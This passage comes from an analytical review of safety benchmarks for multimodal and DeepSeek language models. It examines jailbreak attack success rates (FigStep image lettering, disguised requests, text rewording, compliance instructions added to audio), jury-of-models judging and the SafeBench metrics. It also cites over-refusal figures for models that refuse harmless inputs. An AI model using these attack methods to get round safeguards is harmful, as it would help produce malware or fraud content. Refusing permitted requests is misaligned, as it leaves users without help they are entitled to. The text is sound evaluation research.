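The claim holds for GPT-4V, where both attacks did worse than asking directly. For GPT-4o it holds only on MM-SafetyBench, and even there the attack raised the rate for economic harm from 9.9% to 21.3%. FigStep's attack raised GPT-4o's rate in seven of ten scenarios, including malware (from 14% to 48%) and fraud (from 12% to 48%). The average rose by only 8 points because the rates for illegal activity and adult content, which started very high, fell by about half. Without those two scenarios, the average rose from 8.5% to 24.5%.

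Some of these increases are more trustworthy than others. Llama Guard, usually the strictest judge, still classified 30% of GPT-4o's malware answers as harmful. In health consultation, the fourth judge's rate rose from 2% to 34%, but Llama Guard and ChatGPT found no harmful answers under attack.

A mistake in the text may have made FigStep look weaker than it was. Ying and colleagues support their claim with a hate speech rate of 3.6% for GPT-4o under attack, but their table gives 22.0%. If the scenario has 50 questions, every rate must be a multiple of 2%, so 3.6% can't be right.

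The finding that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to image attacks than GPT-4V is better supported, since both datasets show it. It somewhat conflicts with OpenAI's system card, which reports no text or vision risks beyond those in its earlier documents on GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Ying and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it integrates image and text more closely.

They also offer two guesses about OpenAI's defences. The company may detect the standard sentence that accompanies FigStep's images, and it may apply stricter checks when a picture contains harmful content. Either could explain why an attack does worse than a plain question, but the team saw only the model's answers. They could have tested the first guess simply by pairing the standard sentence with a harmless picture, much as Shen and colleagues paired templates with sums.

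### The DeepSeek evaluation

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested DeepSeek's language models V3 and R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The team built CNSafe, a set of 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English that follows the risk categories of a Chinese government standard. It then disguised 1,000 requests with three known kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 judged the answers. People checked all of V3's and R1's answers to the disguised requests and a sample of the other answers.

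These are the rates of harmful answers to direct requests, averaged over the four categories the team could score:

| Model | Chinese, % | English, % |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| R1 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's language models have robust limits on direct requests. This reasonably describes V3, but not R1 in English, where it gave harmful answers to between 54% and 69% of requests, depending on the category. They also report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages, but almost all of it comes from R1, whose gap is 39.8 points, compared with 3.6 for V3.

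Both DeepSeek models did very badly under attack. V3 gave harmful answers to 95% to 100% of disguised requests in many categories. R1's rates were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English, so R1 was the riskier model only when the requests were direct. Such results were avoidable, since other Chinese models did better. Hunyuan gave harmful answers to only 1.9% of the same disguised requests, although a filter in front of the model could have contributed.

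The researchers attribute R1's higher risk on direct requests to its visible reasoning. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, was also the worst of the five other Chinese models they tested. But R1 and V3 also differ in their training, and the researchers did not score R1's reasoning separately from its final answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and suggests a simpler explanation, that R1 had not had extensive safety training.

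Results from other groups vary widely. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used a Chinese benchmark built on the same government standard and found that R1 gave harmful answers 0% of the time and V3 0.43%. R1 also refused more often (67.6% against 59.8%) but was worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions. Yet their examples show both models suggesting ways to bring about age discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with R1's 0% rate. They also describe a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts.

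Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) found a rate between these extremes. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, they confirmed that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 gave unsafe answers to 12.0% of 1,260 requests, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, so the comparison is partly between a model with a filter and one without. R1's protection seems to have been weak, at least in English, but its weakness can't be summarized in a single percentage.

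### Refusing and failing to understand

The DeepSeek study also tests VL2, a model that takes images and text, with requests from SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench. Attacks that used lettering in images had a success rate 20.3 percentage points higher than attacks that used pictures related to the request. The lettering attacks succeeded 40% of the time for economic harm and 38% for fraud, while the attacks with related pictures reached only 4% to 6% in their worst scenarios.

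When Ying and colleagues read VL2's answers, they found that it often produced meaningless output, such as the same word or symbol repeated. The judge counted this output as safe because it contained nothing harmful. They conclude that VL2's apparent safety came from its poor understanding of images, and that a more capable version might answer the same requests harmfully.

The attack success rate (ASR) does not distinguish refusals from failures to understand, because both count as unsuccessful attacks. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 5 are harmful, 35 are refusals and 60 are meaningless. Its ASR is 5%, but 12.5% of its meaningful answers are harmful. The study does not report how many of VL2's answers were meaningless, so readers cannot make this correction for VL2.

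The earlier study's instructions for its GPT-4o judge would have led to the opposite error. They require a safe answer to be related to the request, so a judge that followed them exactly would have counted VL2's repeated words as successful jailbreaks.

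## SafeBench: a benchmark judged by a panel of language models

In the GPT-4o study, four judges disagreed widely about the same answers. With SafeBench, Ying and colleagues tried to get more reliable verdicts from a panel of models, and replaced the borrowed datasets with their own requests.

The results below come from the October 2024 preprint. The abstract of Ying and colleagues' journal version gives no rates.

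### How language models wrote the questions

The team began by asking ten language models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, which kinds of request they usually refuse. The answers led to 23 sub-categories of risk, grouped into eight categories. The models then wrote requests for each sub-category, and GPT-4o scored the requests for feasibility, harmfulness and applicability. The team kept the 100 highest-scoring requests in each sub-category. Its instructions called for 100 requests per sub-category from each model, so if all ten models produced that many, the team kept about one in ten.

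Another model, Gemma 2, turned each request into a description of a scene, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 made a picture from it. GLM-4V checked whether the picture fitted the request and suggested changes if it didn't. A text-to-speech program produced two recordings of each request, one in a male voice and one in a female voice. Ying and colleagues report a total of 9,200 samples, counting the text, the picture and each recording separately.

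Starting from what models refuse produces a broad list with little effort, but it favours dangers that models already recognise. A kind of request is unlikely to appear in SafeBench if none of the ten models would identify it as something to refuse.

Ying and colleagues also report that SafeBench scores higher on quality than three older datasets, by up to 1.3 points. They measured quality with the same three scores they used to select SafeBench's requests, so SafeBench would naturally do well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether SafeBench is better at exposing unsafe models.

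Four of the 21 tested models had helped build the set: Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini wrote requests, GPT-4o scored them, and GLM-4V checked pictures. This could have given these four an advantage, but probably not a large one, since the commercial models that weren't involved did about as well.

### The jury deliberation protocol

The five jurors are small open models that read only text: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, InternLM2 7B, Qwen 7B and GLM-4 9B. Ying and colleagues instruct each one to play a different character, such as a wise elder or a blunt business professional, in the hope of reducing shared bias.

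Each juror first receives only the request and the answer. It returns a verdict (harmful or not), a safety rating from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest) and its reasons. It then receives the other jurors' verdicts, ratings and reasons, and may change its own. The majority decides the final verdict, and the mean of the five ratings is the answer's score. The juror playing the elder also writes a summary of the reasons.

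Suppose someone asks for a forged letter of reference, and the model declines to write one but describes what makes such letters convincing. The jury might respond like this (the numbers are invented):

| Juror | First verdict | First rating | Verdict after discussion | Rating after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 2 | Harmful | 2 |
| B | Safe | 4 | Harmful | 2 |
| C | Safe | 4 | Safe | 4 |
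| D | Harmful | 2 | Harmful | 2 |
| E | Safe | 3 | Harmful | 2 |
| **Panel** | **Safe, 3 to 2** | **3.0** | **Harmful, 4 to 1** | **2.4** |

Here the discussion reversed the verdict, because B and E accepted that the description was itself useful to a forger. Discussion can also spread one juror's mistake to the others.

To test the panel, five volunteers labelled models' answers to requests from MiniBench, a smaller set of 50 requests from each of ten sub-categories. Ying and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

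$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.89 against the volunteers. If both sides had called half of the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean that they agreed on 94.5% of answers.

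That is a very good result and the best evidence for the protocol. It would be easier to interpret if the preprint also reported how well the volunteers agreed with each other.

The evidence for the discussion is weaker. The average kappa between a juror's verdict and the panel's final verdict rose from 0.37 before discussion to 0.61 after it. But some rise is almost guaranteed when jurors read each other's opinions and can revise their own, and it doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate. Testing that would require comparing both the first and final votes with the human labels. Discussion could even make the panel worse, because a majority vote works best when jurors make different mistakes.

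The jurors are also not independent of the test. All five were among the ten models that wrote the requests, and some are closely related to the models they judge. Qwen-VL-Chat, for instance, is built on Qwen 7B, one of the jurors. Ying and colleagues argue that a diverse panel reduces the effect of any one model's bias. It could plausibly offset one juror's leniency towards a related model, but it doesn't help when all five miss the same problem.

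### Judging without the picture

SafeBench doesn't show the image to the language models on its panel. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Falcon* that judging without the image is a serious fault, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can become harmful next to a particular image. They don't direct this criticism at SafeBench, which they cite only as a sign of concern about harmful output. Their own judge, FalconEye, receives the image and classified 94.2% of responses correctly on 1,800 human-labelled examples, compared with 87.1% for Beaver-dam, an older text-only judge.

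However, FalconEye had also been trained on other examples from the same dataset. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also takes images as input, but scored 80.0% before that training, less than the text-only judge. On a second dataset, the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 scored 75.1%, compared with 70.7% for the version with vision. Xue and colleagues therefore show that training a judge for the task helps a lot, but their results are much less clear on whether giving the judge the image helps.

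The missing picture probably matters little for SafeBench, because the text already states the harmful request. The same jury would be a poor choice for a benchmark where only the image shows the harm.

### What the Safety Risk Index measures

Attack success rate (ASR) treats all harmful answers alike. Ying and colleagues introduced the Safety Risk Index (SRI) to capture degrees of harm, so that detailed instructions for a weapon count as worse than the title of a book on the subject. The preprint prints it as

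$$\mathrm{SRI} = \frac{100}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the "threat response score" of answer $i$, from 0 to 5, and $|D|$ is the number of requests. Read literally, this gives a number between 0 and 500 that rises with the threat. Yet Ying and colleagues describe the index as running from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer.

A higher SRI means a safer model, because the jurors are instructed to rate safety on a scale where 5 is best. The results suggest that the team multiplied the average rating by 20. In one category of the audio test, for example, a model had an ASR of 84% and an SRI of 32.8, which is exactly what this calculation gives if the harmful 84% of answers all got a 1 and the rest got a 5. On this scale the worst possible score is 20, and the invented letter above would get 48. The SafeBench project page *Jailbreak Attack Performance* uses the name "Safety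 Robustness Indices", which better fits a score where higher is safer.

The index adds very little to the ASR. If jurors gave every harmful answer a 1 and every safe answer a 5, the SRI would equal $100 - 0.8 \times \mathrm{ASR}$. This formula predicts the published score to within about two points for 20 of the 21 models. The exception is CogVLM, whose printed average doesn't match its category scores. The jurors seem to have rarely used the middle of the scale, so the averages mostly lack the finer distinctions the index was meant to capture.

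### Results for 21 models

Six of the models were commercial and 15 were open. The table gives a selection, with both measures averaged over the eight categories.

| Model | ASR, % | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 98.4 |
| Phi-3-Vision (open) | 1.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (open) | 10.4 | 90.3 |
| InternVL (open) | 21.9 | 82.1 |
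| Qwen2-VL-7B (open) | 36.4 | 71.8 |
| ShareGPT4V (open) | 38.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (open) | 55.1 | 58.0 |

The commercial models averaged 2.0% and the open ones 28.4%, though Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision did better than four of the six commercial models. GPT-4o did the worst of the six.

The preprint's text names ShareGPT4V as the least safe open model, but three others have higher attack success rates in its table, and Qwen2-VL-2B is the worst by a wide margin. The text also names Phi-3.5-Vision as the best open model, but the older Phi-3-Vision scored better. SafeBench's *Benchmark Results* page repeats both mistakes.

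The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Category | Requests | Average ASR of 21 models, % | GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 400 | 33.1 | 17.0 |
| Violence | 200 | 32.4 | 0.5 |
| Illegal activity | 500 | 25.1 | 0.2 |
| Confidential information | 200 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| Ethics | 200 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Harmful speech | 200 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Opinions and bias | 300 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
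| Professional advice | 300 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

About three quarters of GPT-4o's harmful answers were on cybersecurity, a category that includes penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). SafeBench treats all guidance on penetration testing as unsafe because it "involves unauthorized access", but professional testers normally work with the owner's permission. Some of the answers counted as harmful may therefore be ones that a security engineer would consider ordinary help.

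Professional advice had the lowest attack success rate, but its rate was very high in the BAP study, which counted a missing disclaimer as a successful attack.

### Pictures, backbones and size

The team used MiniBench to study three things that might affect safety. The first test kept the text the same and changed the picture, using a black, white or noisy image, an unrelated picture, a simple picture generated from keywords, or SafeBench's own. SafeBench's pictures produced the most harmful answers. This result looks solid, because MMJailBench later found, with far more models, that relevant pictures help an attack. The black, white, noisy and unrelated pictures also had an effect, but it was inconsistent. Of these four, black images raised CogVLM's ASR the most and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B's the least.

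The second test compared six groups of multimodal models with their backbones. The backbones were safer in all but one group, but a safe backbone didn't guarantee a safe model. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 share a backbone, yet their full-benchmark ASRs were 36.4% and 30.5%. Qwen-VL-Chat had an ASR of only 10.4%, even though its backbone, the older Qwen 7B, was less safe than Qwen2 7B. Ying and colleagues conclude that the training that adds vision matters a great deal and can make up for a weaker backbone.

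Qwen-VL-Chat may also have had a low rate because it often failed to give a useful answer, as DeepSeek's VL2 did. Its advantage disappeared when the team applied jailbreaks, which would fit either explanation.

Larger models were safer in the two families tested. On MiniBench, the ASR fell from 43.1% to 25.8% between the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, and from 31.7% to 15.0% between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *USB*, found the same pattern in four other comparisons, including a rise in safe answers from 27% to 48% between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Safety may not keep improving with size, however, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was slightly less safe than the 7-billion one.

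SafeBench's finding that newer versions can be less safe fits recent models less well. Zheng and colleagues report large improvements in recent generations. For example, the share of safe answers rose from 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 70% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### The audio test

For audio, the team tested three open models on recordings from ten sub-categories. With the male voice, Mini-Omni gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time, Qwen-Audio 29.4% and Qwen2-Audio 12.0%. Changing the voice made little difference, with the largest gap being three percentage points, on Qwen2-Audio, although the text of the preprint gives a maximum of two.

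Qwen2-Audio also accepts text alongside audio, and its ASR rose to about 58% when text was added. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that multimodal input creates serious vulnerabilities. However, the added text was an instruction to comply, a kind of prompt attackers already use against text-only models, and this instruction alone could explain the rise. Adding a neutral sentence instead would have been a fairer test.

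The team acknowledges that it couldn't test audio together with pictures because it lacked suitable models. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) later did so with ten models in *Omni-SafetyBench*, counting only the inputs that a model had understood. For the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6, the rate of harmful answers rose from 16% with one kind of input to 45% with two and 59% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 5% to 11%. These results support the group's conclusion much better than its own audio test does, though the size of the effect depends on the model.

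### A simple rewording beats BAP

SafeBench's requests are undisguised, but they can also be turned into attacks. Ying and colleagues applied three attacks to MiniBench: BAP, the persuasion attack PAP, and LPT, a simple rewording of the text that leaves the picture unchanged. The table gives the ASRs in per cent.

| Model | Plain | Rewording (LPT) | PAP | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.1 | 35.2 | 70 | 46 | 54 |
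| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 30.5 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4 | 68 | 50 | 52 |

The rewording beat BAP by 16 points on every model, and BAP was barely ahead of PAP, which, like the rewording, changes only the text. This result, from the group's own experiment, casts some doubt on the claim that attacking picture and text together works best. BAP's ablations also suggest that the wording accounts for most of the attack's success.

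The sample may have been small, since all nine attack rates are even whole numbers. That would be expected with 50 requests but unlikely with 500. Chance could produce a 16-point gap on 50 requests for one model, but is less likely to do so for three.

The plain rates are also not quite comparable with the others. The table presents them as MiniBench results, but they are identical to the results on the full benchmark. The four models with separate MiniBench scores all did 7 to 12 points better on MiniBench than on the full benchmark, so the attacks probably added more than the table suggests.

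Ying and colleagues averaged the nine attack rates to get 56.2%, and compared this with results on three older datasets. The project page presents SafeBench's higher average as evidence of the dataset's quality. But the older datasets came with their own attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the strength of the attacks from the quality of the requests. A fair comparison would apply the same three attacks to plain requests from every dataset.

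### Reception and later benchmarks

Other researchers have used SafeBench mostly as a source of data. The organisers of the ATLAS competition drew on it, and Zheng and colleagues included it among the 13 datasets they started from when building USB. They also tested ten models on SafeBench, and GPT-4o judged an average of 75.7% of the answers safe, which made it the fourth hardest of 12 benchmarks. SafeBench's own jury had found a similar overall rate, 79.2%, across a different set of models.

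Zheng and colleagues mainly criticize SafeBench's coverage. USB divides harm into 61 categories and four combinations of risky or safe text with risky or safe images, which makes 244 cells. SafeBench has more than 20 examples in only 6.1% of them, or about 15 cells. No single older dataset covered more than 31%, and low figures result partly from measuring older benchmarks by a newer one's categories. Zheng and colleagues also state that existing benchmarks have fewer than 21 categories, although their table lists 23 for SafeBench.

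The missing combinations are a bigger problem than the missing topics. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that in existing multimodal benchmarks the text often reveals the danger in the picture, so a model can refuse without looking at the image. Their criticism is general, but it applies to SafeBench, whose pictures illustrate requests that are already explicit. On USB, GPT-4o gave safe answers to 72% to 87% of requests with risky text, depending on the subject and picture, but only 26% to 48% when the text looked harmless. USB excludes requests that no open model answered harmfully, which lowers all these rates but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-4o's 3.4% on SafeBench therefore measures its response to explicit requests and is a poor guide to its safety with images more generally.

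SafeBench also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave models about 300 harmless inputs. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model on SafeBench, refused 25.8% of them, compared with 6.4% for GPT-4o. At least part of Claude's lead may therefore reflect general caution.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) likewise lists SafeBench as lacking tests of over-refusal and of understanding across text and image. It also lists tests of bias and hallucination as missing. The point about bias needs qualifying, because one of SafeBench's 23 sub-categories covers biased content.

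*OutSafe-Bench* (2026) also uses a panel of models as judges, but gives its members different weights. Its designers checked the results against human ratings on 936 samples. Jia and colleagues' OmniSafeBench-MM has a similar name to SafeBench but is a separate toolbox for testing attacks and defences.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that 100 requests per sub-category can't represent everything users might ask, and that they left out some extreme material, such as malicious requests about national leaders, for legal and ethical reasons. They also acknowledge that five jurors need more computing power than a simpler judge.

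The group promises an "up-to-date leaderboard" in the SafeBench abstract but has not kept it current. In January 2026, when the journal version was published with 24 models, the project's home page still described the original 21.
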